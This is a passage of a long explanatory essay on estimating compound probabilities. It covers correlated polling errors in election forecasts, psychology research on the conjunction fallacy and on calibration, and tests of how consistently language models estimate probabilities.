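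Now suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the polls in all three states understate his support. If they do, he has a 65 percent chance in each state, and otherwise he has a 5 percent chance. His marginal probability in each state is still 20 percent:

0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20

But his chance of winning all three is now more than eight times as high:

0.25 × 0.65³ + 0.75 × 0.05³ ≈ 6.9 percent

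The polling error is a shared factor, like the tennis player's unknown success rate. If Trump wins one of the states, his chance of winning a second rises from 20 to 54 percent, because the first win suggests the polls are wrong.

| States Trump wins | If the states are independent | With the shared polling error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 65% |
| One | 38% | 16% |
| Two | 10% | 12% |
| All three | 0.8% | 6.9% |

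He wins an average of 0.6 states in both columns. The shared error makes him more likely to win every state and more likely to lose every state, so whether it helps him depends on how many he needs. His chance of winning at least one falls from 49 to 35 percent.

In the real election, Trump needed only one of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin because he had also won Florida, North Carolina and other close states. Forecasters had to consider all of these states together. Errors shared across states widen the range of possible electoral vote totals, which improves the chances of the candidate who is behind in the expected total.

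### What the confident forecasts assumed

FiveThirtyEight's simulations included a national polling error and errors that affected particular regions or groups of voters. FiveThirtyEight said this assumption that polling errors are correlated was the most important reason its forecast gave Trump a better chance than the others did. Another reason was that its model added uncertainty when more voters were uncommitted. In the final national polls, about 12 percent of voters had not committed to either main candidate, compared with 3 percent in 2012.

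FiveThirtyEight was defending its own work, so the accounts of forecasters who had been more confident in Clinton are better evidence. Sam Wang's site at Princeton had published two probabilities that she would win, 93 percent and over 99 percent. The second was higher because it also used information about her position earlier in the campaign, and it was the one The New York Times included in its comparison.

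Wang later traced his overconfidence to a single line of code. In the spring of 2016 he had set the systematic error in the state polls at less than 1 point, and he did not revisit it until it seemed too late to change. The actual error was about 2 points. He calculated that this value would have lowered Clinton's probability of winning from 93 percent to 68. Trump's would have been 32 percent, slightly higher than FiveThirtyEight's estimate.

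A simple calculation shows why this setting mattered. On the eve of the election, Wang estimated that the Electoral College would be tied if every state moved 1.1 points towards Trump. If the shared error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 0.75 points, Trump has a 7 percent chance of beating Clinton. With a standard deviation of 2 points, he has a 29 percent chance. Wang's own model gives slightly different numbers. He chose 2 points after seeing the result, but the record of earlier national polls could have suggested a similar value beforehand.

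Nautilus' *The devil in the data* compares two imaginary models of a state like Michigan, where Clinton led the polls by about 3.5 points. The first model gives her a 70 percent chance of winning and the second gives her 99 percent. Correcting for polls that overstate her lead by 2 points lowers the forecasts to 59 and 84 percent, and a 4-point correction lowers them to 47 and 37 percent. The second forecast falls further because that model allows for very little error of any other kind.

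The article concludes that forecasters should replace probabilities with a verbal scale, or at least show how much their numbers would change if the polls shared an error. The second suggestion is useful, but forecasters can build the possibility of a shared error into the probability itself. They don't need to know the error's size or direction, because they can average over the possible errors, as FiveThirtyEight did.

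Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, made a different mistake with the same effect. He and a colleague, Kremp, had updated a forecast with estimates based on early votes. Their model allowed polling errors to be correlated between states, but it treated the errors in the early-vote estimates as independent. In *Election forecasting updating error*, Gelman blamed the assumption of independence for probabilities that were wrongly close to 100 percent. The estimates required extrapolating from people who had already voted to those who had not, and a mistake in that step could easily affect many states. Gelman also suspected that the model had set the correlations between polling errors too low.

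One reader objected that the real problem was the polls' failure to measure how people would vote. Another replied that even large errors would average out if they were independent, so the failure mattered because the polls were wrong in the same direction. The two explanations are compatible. Bad samples caused the errors, and some forecasters didn't allow for them because they assumed the errors were independent.

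### Can a forecaster get the correlations wrong?

Four years later, FiveThirtyEight's model included correlations between states, but some of them looked strange. Gelman (2020), in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, examined 40,000 of the site's simulations of the race between Trump and Joe Biden. Trump won Alaska in 80 percent of the simulations in which he lost New Jersey, but in only 58 percent of those in which he won New Jersey. New Jersey is safely Democratic, so a Republican victory there would normally indicate a national landslide, and Trump should then have been almost certain to win Alaska.

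Trump's vote shares in Washington and Mississippi had an even stranger correlation of −0.42, on a scale from −1, when two quantities move in exactly opposite directions, to 1, when they move together. He won Mississippi in 90 percent of the simulations in which he lost Washington, but in only 31 percent of those in which he won Washington.

Gelman argued that such numbers come from confusing how much states differ with how much their forecast errors differ. Washington and Mississippi vote very differently, but a late national swing or a failure of the polls could make the forecasts for both wrong in the same direction. Silver replied that his correlations came from detailed data on voters, and that the criticisms were "more debatable than wrong". One of Gelman's readers suggested that an enormous upset in one state might have a purely local cause.

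The 2016 results give some support to Silver's position. Clinton beat her polls in Washington but fell short of them across the Midwest, so polling errors can run in opposite directions. But Trump was so far behind in Washington in 2020 that winning the state would almost certainly have required a large national shift in addition to such an error. Gelman's objection is convincing for cases this extreme.

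Correlations that are too low can also distort the forecasts for individual states. Suppose there are 50 states of equal size, every state's error has the same standard deviation s, and every pair of errors has the same correlation c. The standard deviation of the national error is then:

s × √(c + (1 − c)/50)

If a forecaster wants a national error of 3 points and assumes a correlation of 0.8 between state errors, each state's error must be about 3.3 points. With a correlation of 0.3, more of the state errors cancel out, so each must be about 5.4 points. The national forecast then looks reasonable, but the state forecasts are too uncertain. Gelman and colleagues suspected this problem when FiveThirtyEight gave a 95 percent range of 42 to 60 percent for Biden's share of the two-party vote in Florida, a closely divided state where he was polling at 52 percent.

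Gelman was working on a rival forecast for The Economist, which had nearly the opposite fault. Biden won Ohio in 13,789 of its 40,000 simulations, and he won the presidency in all 13,789. Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman explained in *How to think about extremely unlikely events* that their model combined high correlations between states with a distribution that made very large errors extremely rare. Ohio leaned Republican, so a Biden victory there should have meant that he was doing well nationally. But they wondered whether he should have lost the presidency in at least a few of those simulations, since something unusual could happen in Ohio alone.

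Gelman and colleagues considered making large errors more common in their model, and recommended adding them to the national error instead of separately to each state. Adding them to each state independently would have weakened the correlations between states when a landslide was most likely. Raising these correlations doesn't always change the forecast much. In 2020, after Gelman and colleagues fixed several problems in the model and increased the correlations, Biden's probability of winning the popular vote fell only from 99 to 98 percent.

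### The effect of correlation in 2024

Comparing forecasts from different sites can't isolate the effect of correlation between states, because the sites also treat polls and undecided voters differently. In *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, Chernov, Elenev and Song (2024) ran the same model with and without that correlation. They used polls, economic data and the prices of bets on individual states to estimate how voters' preferences moved together in ten states during the 2024 race between Trump and Kamala Harris. Shortly before the election, their model gave Trump a 72.6 percent chance of winning. When they removed the correlation but kept his chance in each state the same, his overall chance rose to about 90 percent.

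Chernov and colleagues (2025) published a revised version after the election, with data up to 25 October 2024. It gave Trump an 84.2 percent chance of winning with correlations and 96.8 percent without them. His average total was about 298 electoral votes in both cases, 28 more than the 270 he needed. The standard deviation of the total was 26 votes with correlations and 13 without, so the average was about one standard deviation above 270 in the first case and about two in the second.

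The calculation that wrongly treated the states as independent gave Trump's win a higher probability, but that doesn't make it the better method. Assuming independence makes almost any clear favourite look safer, and the favourite usually wins. Over many elections, forecasts made this way would be right less often than their probabilities implied.

Chernov and colleagues may also have overstated the effect of correlation. They deliberately compared two extremes, one with no correlation and one in which two shared factors accounted for all the uncertainty about the ten states. In the revised version, Harris had a 24 percent chance of winning Wisconsin, but she won it in every simulation in which she won Pennsylvania. Some events could affect one of these states without affecting the other, so correlation probably makes less difference than the 13 to 17 percentage points between their forecasts.

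### The 2026 midterms

Polls again missed mostly in the same direction in the congressional elections of November 2026, this time underestimating Democrats. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average, and beat them in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the polls in each race had been equally likely to miss in either direction, independently of the other races, the chance of either party beating its polls in at least 18 races would have been only about 0.4 percent.

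The cause seems to have been different from 2016. G. Elliott Morris, who had worked on The Economist's 2020 model, found that his own polls had reached a politically representative sample, and that pollsters had mostly misjudged which of those people would vote. Methods that relied most on whether people had voted before appeared to do worst. A pollster could therefore have corrected the mistakes of 2016 and still shared an error with other pollsters.

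Forecasters had prepared for such a miss, though they couldn't know its direction. On election day, Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quoted Morris's estimate that Democrats would have 54 Senate seats if the polls were as wrong as in the previous two midterms, but only 50 if they missed as they had in recent presidential years. The simulations on Morris's site, FiftyPlusOne, allowed for such misses. Each simulated election had one national error that moved every race, plus separate errors for each chamber of Congress, region, state, group of similar House districts and individual race. According to the site, treating the races as independent would make a swing of 40 House seats look essentially impossible, although one happens every decade or so.

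The right amount of correlation also depends on the type of election. Silver, by then at his own site, Silver Bulletin, assumed that races are less correlated in midterms than in presidential years, because midterms have no presidential contest to move them in the same direction. In 2022, for example, Republicans did unusually well in New York and New Jersey but not in most of the country. A forecaster who applied the 2016 correlations to a midterm would overestimate the chance of lopsided results.

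Forecasters still disagreed in 2026, though less than in 2016. According to *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026), the final estimates of the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate ranged from about 50 percent at The Economist to 82 percent at Silver Bulletin. The Republicans' chance therefore ranged from 18 to about 50 percent, so the highest estimate was less than three times the lowest. In 2016, the highest estimate of Trump's chance was at least 29 times the lowest. Better treatment of shared errors may have helped narrow the gap, but the forecasters also combined polls with other evidence in different ways.

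Democrats won both chambers, but one more result isn't enough to determine how strong the correlations should be. FiftyPlusOne estimated its shared errors from roughly 100,000 past forecast errors, which came from only about ten elections. As Gelman and colleagues point out, ten elections in 50 states don't provide 500 independent tests, because the states' errors are correlated.

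## Do people judge compound events too high or too low?

Psychologists have studied how people estimate the chance that several things will all happen for more than fifty years, and have mostly found the estimates too high. This doesn't necessarily contradict the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes probabilities come out too low, because most of the experiments asked people to estimate the whole event directly rather than multiply separate estimates of its steps.

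### Linda and the forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students had to say whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second option. This error is called the conjunction fallacy: every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first.

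Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how well each answer fitted the description. When they left out the description and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the answers correctly. Training in statistics also helped. In a version that asked for ratings from 1 to 9, 82 percent of undergraduates made the mistake, compared with 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

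Their experiments on forecasts are closer to the chains that people build about the future. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their answers averaged 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. These answers averaged 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, even though the invasion is an extra condition. (Both averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few large answers.)

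An invasion would give the superpowers a reason to break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely the break would be after an invasion than how likely it is that both will happen, and that the easier judgement raises their answer. That judgement is a conditional probability. It is the right number for the second step of a chain, but it is too high for the whole event because it leaves out how unlikely the invasion is.

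Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce mistakes, so the results can't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary forecasting.

### What do people think the question means?

Critics have argued that many people who fail the Linda question read it differently. Next to "bank teller and feminist", the answer "bank teller" can seem to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. On that reading the students chose sensibly, because Linda probably is a feminist. In everyday speech, "probable" can also mean something closer to "plausible".

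Tversky and Kahneman tried to exclude these readings. They changed the shorter answer to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement, and 57 percent of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. They also asked students to choose a statement to bet on to win $10, without mentioning probability, and 56 percent picked the feminist bank teller.

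*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews later experiments in which people placed bets or could choose "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate answer. Between 10 and 50 percent still made the mistake. When experimenters asked how many women in a group of women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, typically 20 to 40 percent made it. Misreading may therefore explain much of the original 85 percent, but it doesn't explain all of it.

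It is also a poor explanation for Tversky and Kahneman's results with doctors. On average, 91 percent of the doctors ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone. Tversky and Kahneman then asked 62 of them how they had understood the question. Sixty said they had read each symptom as one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

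The forecasters in Istanbul had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", because each of them saw only one version of the question. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* makes this point, and also warns about futurists who keep adding details to their predictions.

### How far are direct estimates from the truth?

Someone can avoid the conjunction fallacy and still give a direct estimate that is much too high. If two independent events each have a 50 percent chance, an estimate of 45 percent for both satisfies the conjunction rule, but the correct answer is 25 percent. To measure this kind of error, researchers need events whose true probabilities they know.

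In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) showed 29 students five boxes of marbles on a computer screen, each with its own mixture of solid and striped marbles. The students watched the computer draw 40 marbles from each box, then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or a particular kind from each of two boxes. The draws were independent, so the correct answer for two boxes was the product of the two proportions. Estimates for one box were 3 percentage points too high on average, while estimates for two boxes were 18 points too high. After the students had seen twice as many marbles, their estimates for two boxes followed the true values more closely, but were still 17 points too high on average.

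Earlier studies had compared people's estimates for a combination of events with the product of their estimates for its parts. The product was usually lower, but that doesn't prove the direct estimates were wrong. Positive dependence between the parts could justify the difference in those studies, but the marbles had no such dependence.

### Anchoring on a single step

People may estimate the probability of a compound event by starting from the probability of a single step and adjusting too little. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) tested this idea by asking people to choose between a bet on one event and a bet on a series of events. An example of such a choice would be between a bet on a coin landing heads and a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, putting each marble back after drawing it. The marble bet has a 0.9⁷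 ≈ 48 percent chance of winning, so the coin is slightly better, but someone who starts from 90 percent and adjusts too little will prefer the marbles.

The choices in Bar-Hillel's experiment fitted this explanation. People overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would, as expected if they stayed too close to the probability of a single event.

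Anchoring can make an estimate too low even when each step is likely to go well. In *Experimental Investigation of Percieved Risk in Random Walk Processes*, Gneezy and Das (1996) described a number that goes up or down by 1 at each of ten stages, and asked people for the chance that it would finish no lower than it started. Estimates clustered around the probability of a rise at a single stage. If that probability is 60 percent, the true chance is 83 percent, because five rises in ten stages are enough. In *Probability Judgements in Multi-Stage Problems*, Gneezy (1996) also found that people underestimated the chance of long-run success when a rise was more likely than a fall.

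Whether an anchored estimate is too high or too low therefore depends on what counts as success. The chance of ten rises in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent, so an answer near 60 percent would be about a hundred times too high. A chain is similar, since every step has to succeed.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

In 2009 Juslin, Nilsson and Winman proposed that people tend to combine probabilities by averaging them. Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, attributes this to the limits of working memory. People consider one piece of information at a time and move their estimate up or down, which amounts to taking a weighted average. When the inputs are rough guesses from small samples, averaging is often as accurate as following probability theory.

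Nilsson and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea for two events:

estimate = 0.8 × the lower probability + 0.2 × the higher probability

For two events with chances of 50 and 80 percent, the formula gives a 56 percent chance that both happen. If the events are independent, the correct answer is 40 percent. Even with the strongest possible positive dependence, it is only 50 percent, the upper Fréchet bound. That bound is the smaller of the two chances, and an average can't be lower than that, so averaging almost always gives too high an answer.

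The formula predicted most students' answers about the marbles better than multiplication did. In another experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave students memory aids for the single probabilities. The students then overestimated the combinations less, and multiplication predicted their answers better than before.

If people average the probabilities of events, adding a likely event to an unlikely one should raise their estimate. Juslin describes studies of football bettors with at least ten years of experience, who were extremely accurate at turning the odds for single matches into probabilities. But when researchers added a likely result to an unlikely one, and then added another likely result, the bettors thought the combined bet was more probable and were willing to pay more for it.

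Averaging could also explain why people commit the conjunction fallacy when the events involve different people, such as Bob being a bank teller and Linda being a feminist. In these cases, they can't be comparing one person with a stereotype of the whole combination.

### Random errors in judgement

Costello and Watts argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. In their model, a person estimates how often something happens by recalling past cases and counting those in which it happened. The person misreads each case with a small probability d, either missing a case that should count or counting one that shouldn't. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is:

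P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = P + d − 2dP

When P is below one half, the errors raise the average estimate, because there are more cases that could be counted by mistake than cases that could be missed. When P is above one half, the errors lower it. A long compound event often has a probability below one half, so these errors tend to make a direct estimate of it too high. The steps of a chain often have probabilities above one half, so the same errors tend to make the estimates for those steps too low.

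Costello and Watts didn't design the model for conditional probabilities, but if it applies to those too, the same random errors can produce both biases. The table gives average results for a chain of six steps with d = 0.1, assuming every step has the same conditional probability and the errors at different steps are independent.

| True conditional probability of each step | True joint probability | Average direct estimate | Average product of the step estimates |
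|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% | 31% | 16% |
| 90% | 53% | 53% | 30% |
| 95% | 74% | 69% | 40% |

With steps at 80 percent, the direct estimate is too high and the product is too low. With steps at 95 percent, both are too low, the product by much more.

The model also predicts that the errors cancel in certain sums. Costello and Watts asked people for the probabilities of A, of B, of "A and B" and of "A or B". The first two should add up to the same total as the last two, and on average people's answers came very close to this.

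Random errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. Nilsson and colleagues found that students whose answers varied more between repetitions of the same question were no more likely to commit the conjunction fallacy. Under the model, the average estimate for two events together also can't exceed the average for one of them, but the Istanbul forecasters' average estimate was higher for an invasion and a suspension than for a suspension alone.

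### One event judged both ways

The tennis player at the new club has a 50 percent chance of winning each match, taken alone, but a 14 percent chance of winning six in a row. Suppose two club members, Ben and Anna, estimate her chance of winning all six. Ben thinks about the whole run at once. He starts at 50 percent, lowers his estimate because six wins are harder than one, and says 30 percent. (If he had averaged the six matches, he would have said 50 percent.) Anna multiplies together the 50 percent chances for the six matches and gets 1.6 percent.

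Ben and Anna agree about every match taken alone. Ben's answer is about twice the correct one because he doesn't lower his estimate enough for the number of wins required, which is the mistake the psychologists found. Anna commits the multiple-stage fallacy by multiplying marginal probabilities, so her answer is about a ninth of the correct one.

One person can also have both tendencies. In the marble experiment, two boxes each contained 95 percent solid marbles, but the students' estimates for them averaged 83 and 82 percent. Multiplying these averages gives a 68 percent chance of drawing a solid marble from both boxes, while the correct answer is 90 percent. Yet when the same students estimated combined probabilities directly, their answers were 18 points too high on average across all the combinations.

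A product can also come out too high when the steps are unlikely and people overestimate each one. Only 5 percent of the marbles in each of those two boxes were striped, but the students' estimates for them averaged 24 and 27 percent. Multiplying these gives about 6.5 percent for two striped marbles, 26 times the correct 0.25 percent.

### How a warning against one bias can produce the other

Suppose Ben reads about Linda and learns that people forget that extra conditions lower a probability. He drops his estimate of 30 percent, lists the six matches and multiplies six 50 percent chances together, as Anna did, to get 1.6 percent. He has avoided a well-known bias, but his estimate has gone from twice the correct probability to a ninth of it.

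Under the conjunction rule, six wins can't be more likely than five, but the rule doesn't determine how much less likely they are. For this player, adding the sixth match should lower the joint probability by only a seventh, from 1/6 to 1/7, but Ben halves it.

A reader can also apply the warning to a number that doesn't need it. Multiplying already lowers the probability at each step. If the conditional probabilities in a chain are correct, a reader who lowers the product further because the story has many details is making the same correction twice.

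Anna can make the opposite mistake if she reads about the multiple-stage fallacy, decides never to multiply again and gives whatever number feels right for the whole run. If she thinks as Ben first did, she will say 30 percent. Yudkowsky warned against both errors, but his advice to give up chains leaves people with direct estimates. Nilsson and colleagues point to hundreds of studies in which people overestimated compound events. These studies show that a direct estimate isn't a neutral standard for judging a chain, but they don't show that direct estimates are worse than chains, because most of them compared people's answers with each other instead of with the truth.

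Counting imaginary cases may help with both errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of students gave the combination the higher number. Only 25 percent made this mistake when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. The rate fell to 11 percent when students also estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55 before judging the combination.

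A forecaster can build a chain in the same way, by imagining 100 cases and asking at each step how many of the remaining ones succeed. The number of successes can't rise from one step to the next, and each estimate applies only to cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. But Tversky and Kahneman didn't test the method on long chains, and the forecaster still has to judge how much the earlier successes should change the next estimate.

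### Do language models give consistent answers?

Researchers have recently run similar tests on language models. Famous questions may no longer be good tests, because a model can learn the answers from its training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that a model called Jev answered a question like Linda's correctly 500 times out of 500, but was wrong all 500 times on an edited version that tested the same rule. Jev had probably learned to recognise the original question without learning to apply the rule.

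Other models did better on a wider range of questions. *OptimismBench* (2026) included 50 English items about the conjunction rule. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never violated the rule, while Haiku 4.5 violated it 5 percent of the time and Mistral Large 10 percent.

A model can satisfy the conjunction rule and still give a direct estimate that is inconsistent with its estimates for the parts. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models for such inconsistencies. Some of the tasks used claims that were true only if several smaller claims were all true, along with reports from sources of varying reliability. Potash asked each model for the probability of the whole claim. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability of an unknown fact, such as whether one of the smaller claims was true, and for the probability of the whole claim under each possibility. Potash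 then combined these separate answers into a second estimate and compared it with the direct one.

Across all the tasks, the two numbers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5. The gaps were larger for other models, but not always in the same direction. On the compound claims, direct estimates from Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to be higher than the combined ones, as in the experiments on people, while those from Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to be lower.

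Neither the combined nor the direct estimates were more accurate for every model. When the two differed widely, Gemini's combined estimate was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct estimates had smaller errors on average. These comparisons cover all of Potash's tasks, so they don't show which method works better for compound claims in particular.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the way people use the models. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) notes that forecasting systems usually ask a model about each event separately, so nothing keeps the answers consistent. A model might give a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5. Similarly, none of the Istanbul forecasters who estimated the chance of an invasion and a suspension had also estimated the chance of a suspension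 alone.

Extra detail can also make the answers less consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B which company a share belonged to, its probabilities for the next day's return became less consistent, and adding a news headline made them even less so.

A model that builds a chain also has to update its estimate for each step on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally updated their probabilities incorrectly when they answered without reasoning first. They did far better when they could reason and run code. But in Potash's tests, longer reasoning wasn't associated with more consistent answers. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 17,000.

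## Why do people avoid near-certain probabilities for single steps?

A forecaster who caps the probability of every step also caps the probability of the whole chain, whatever the steps lead to. The first two columns of percentages in the table show how high the steps' probabilities must be, on average, for the outcome to be likely. (The average is the geometric mean, the single number that would give the same product if every step had it.) The last two columns show the highest probability the whole chain can have when every step is capped.

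| Steps | Average needed for a 90% outcome | Average needed for a 50% outcome | Highest product if no step exceeds 80% | Highest product if no step exceeds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.5% | 79.4% | 51% | 86% |
| 6 | 98.3% | 89.1% | 26% | 74% |
| 12 | 99.1% | 94.4% | 7% | 54% |
| 24 | 99.6% | 97.2% | 0.5% | 29% |

If the overall chance of success stays the same, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the chance that each step fails. When a chain of 24 steps has a 90 percent chance of succeeding as a whole, a typical step fails only about once in 230 cases.

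Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether he was accusing people of too much confidence or too little. The same chain can have both problems. Estimates of 80 percent are too cautious for steps that are nearly sure to succeed, but multiplying them gives a tiny probability, which is a very confident prediction that the outcome won't happen.

### Splitting one step into several

Since splitting a step shouldn't change the product, a forecaster can use it to test a chain. Suppose a tourist thinks she has an 80 percent chance of getting a visa before her flight. She then splits this into four steps: the consulate accepts her papers, officials decide in time, they approve her, and the post brings back her passport. Even if she gives each step 90 percent, the product is only 66 percent. To agree with her first estimate, the four steps must average 94.6 percent, for example:

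0.98 × 0.96 × 0.88 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80

If the two answers differ, the test doesn't show which one is wrong. Splitting the step may have reminded the tourist of a real danger, such as a postal strike, in which case she should lower the 80 percent. If she can't name a danger she had overlooked, her estimates for the four steps are probably too low.

She could also scale the four numbers until they multiply to 80 percent, but some evidence from language models suggests that it is better to go back to the reasons. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* compared ways of repairing inconsistent forecasts by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent numbers lowered the score by 2.8 percent.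 Having a second model repair them lowered it by 9.3 percent when that model could read the reasoning behind the forecasts, but by only 2.7 percent when it couldn't. The questions were not chains, though some were nested, with one event implying another.

### How often are near-certain forecasts wrong?

People who say they are almost certain are wrong more often than their stated probabilities imply. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported this in 1977, and Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found it again in a much larger study of real forecasts, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. They analysed 494,552 forecasts from a tournament run for the US intelligence community, in which 2,860 people gave probabilities for the answers to 344 questions about world events over three years.

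The forecasters were well calibrated overall. They gave their favoured answer an average probability of 65.4 percent, and it was right 63.3 percent of the time. But their highest forecasts were too confident. Forecasts of 95 percent came true 90 percent of the time, and forecasts of 100 percent came true only 84 percent of the time. If the steps of a chain were like these forecasts, multiplying ten steps at 95 percent would give 60 percent, which is too high, because ten steps at the true rate of 90 percent give 35 percent.

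But the tournament's organisers had tried to leave out easy questions, those about events with a probability below 10 percent or above 90 percent. With few near-certain events to forecast, people who gave near-certain answers were likely to be wrong. Nobody filters the steps of a chain this way, and a careful author may list many steps that are almost sure to succeed. Psychologists have also found that people are most overconfident on hard questions and tend to be underconfident on very easy ones.

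The tournament also bears on Yudkowsky's worry that people who learn about overconfidence will become too cautious. Moore and colleagues gave some forecasters an hour of training that warned them about overconfidence and also mentioned the risk of underconfidence. Forecasters who worked alone were overconfident by 2.0 percentage points with training and 4.3 without it. In teams, the figures were 0.7 and 2.8. The trained forecasters therefore didn't become underconfident on average, though they could still have been too cautious about the easiest questions.

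Organisations sometimes give near-certain numbers without good reason. Plous writes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that NASA's official estimate of the risk of catastrophic failure was 1 in 100,000 launches before Challenger exploded on the twenty-fifth shuttle mission. If that estimate had been right, the chance of such a failure in 25 launches would have been about 1 in 4,000.

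### The same judgements can be too cautious and too bold

Random error can make one person look underconfident and overconfident at once. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) wanted to explain why researchers who started from events with known probabilities found people's estimates too moderate, while those who started from people's estimates found them too extreme. They reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on which starting point they used. They explained this with a model in which people have accurate judgements but add random error when they report them.

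Suppose a forecaster judges 200 steps, 100 with a 95 percent chance of success and 100 with a 75 percent chance. She knows that every step has one of these two chances, but she mixes them up one time in five.

| | She writes 95% | She writes 75% | Average of what she writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps with a 95% chance | 80 steps | 20 steps | 91% |
| 100 steps with a 75% chance | 20 steps | 80 steps | 79% |
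| Share that succeed | 91% | 79% | |

She looks too cautious in the first row, where her estimates for the near-certain steps average only 91 percent, and overconfident in the first column, where only 91 percent of the steps she marks as 95 percent succeed.

Yudkowsky's complaint is about steps that really are near-certain, so it concerns the row. The tournament results concern the column, so they can't refute him. If all ten steps of a chain have a 95 percent chance, the chain has a 60 percent chance of success, but her estimates will multiply to 39 percent on average. But if someone sees only that she has written 95 percent ten times, and each step was equally likely to be of either kind, the product of 60 percent is too high and the right answer is 39 percent.

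Random error is therefore a reason to raise the estimates in a chain only when there is separate evidence that the steps are nearly certain, such as a long record of similar steps succeeding.

Not everyone errs towards the middle. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, asked people to track a changing probability and found that their estimates were unbiased on average across the whole scale. Other experiments have found estimates that were too close to the middle, and some have found ones that were too extreme.

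### Why averages need to be more extreme

Moving the average of many people's probability estimates closer to 0 or 100 percent, which forecasters call extremizing, often makes it more accurate. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two explanations in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, the first of which is random error near the ends of the scale. Someone who believes an event is 98 percent likely can give an estimate at most 2 points too high but many more points too low, so errors pull the average towards 50 percent. They don't affect the median, the middle forecast, in this way.

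In the other explanation, nobody makes a mistake. Suppose two people start from even odds on an event, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. Each is right to say 70 percent given what they know, and the average of their estimates is also 70 percent. But together, the two pieces of evidence justify odds of 49 to 9 (7 to 3 multiplied by itself), or 84 percent.

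The success of extremizing is therefore weak evidence that individuals avoid near-certain numbers. Extremizing matters more for chains that average a panel's estimates at each step. If each average is 90 percent but the panel's combined evidence justifies 95, six steps multiply to 53 percent instead of 74.

The amount of extremizing is also hard to choose. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that extremizing gives the analyst an extra number to set, and a value that worked well on one set of questions may not suit another.

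### Do language models hedge towards the middle?

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) argues that language models are too cautious as forecasters. In one example, the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. The model estimated that the chance of someone breaking the record in a given week was about 0.13 percent. It then mentioned a possible time trial at the Olympic pool and a possible error on Wikipedia, and lowered its answer from 98 to 97 percent "to hedge". Cielo kept the record. One percentage point hardly matters in a single forecast, but the probability of completing ten steps is 82 percent if each step is given 98 percent, and 74 percent if each is given 97.

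Alur and colleagues corrected for this caution with a formula that changes a probability p to:

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = √3 (about 1.73), the correction changes a forecast of 80 percent to 92 percent and leaves 50 percent unchanged. On 498 questions, it lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. But the correction was applied to the average of ten separate runs of the model, so some of the gain may have come from offsetting the effect of averaging, as with human forecasters.

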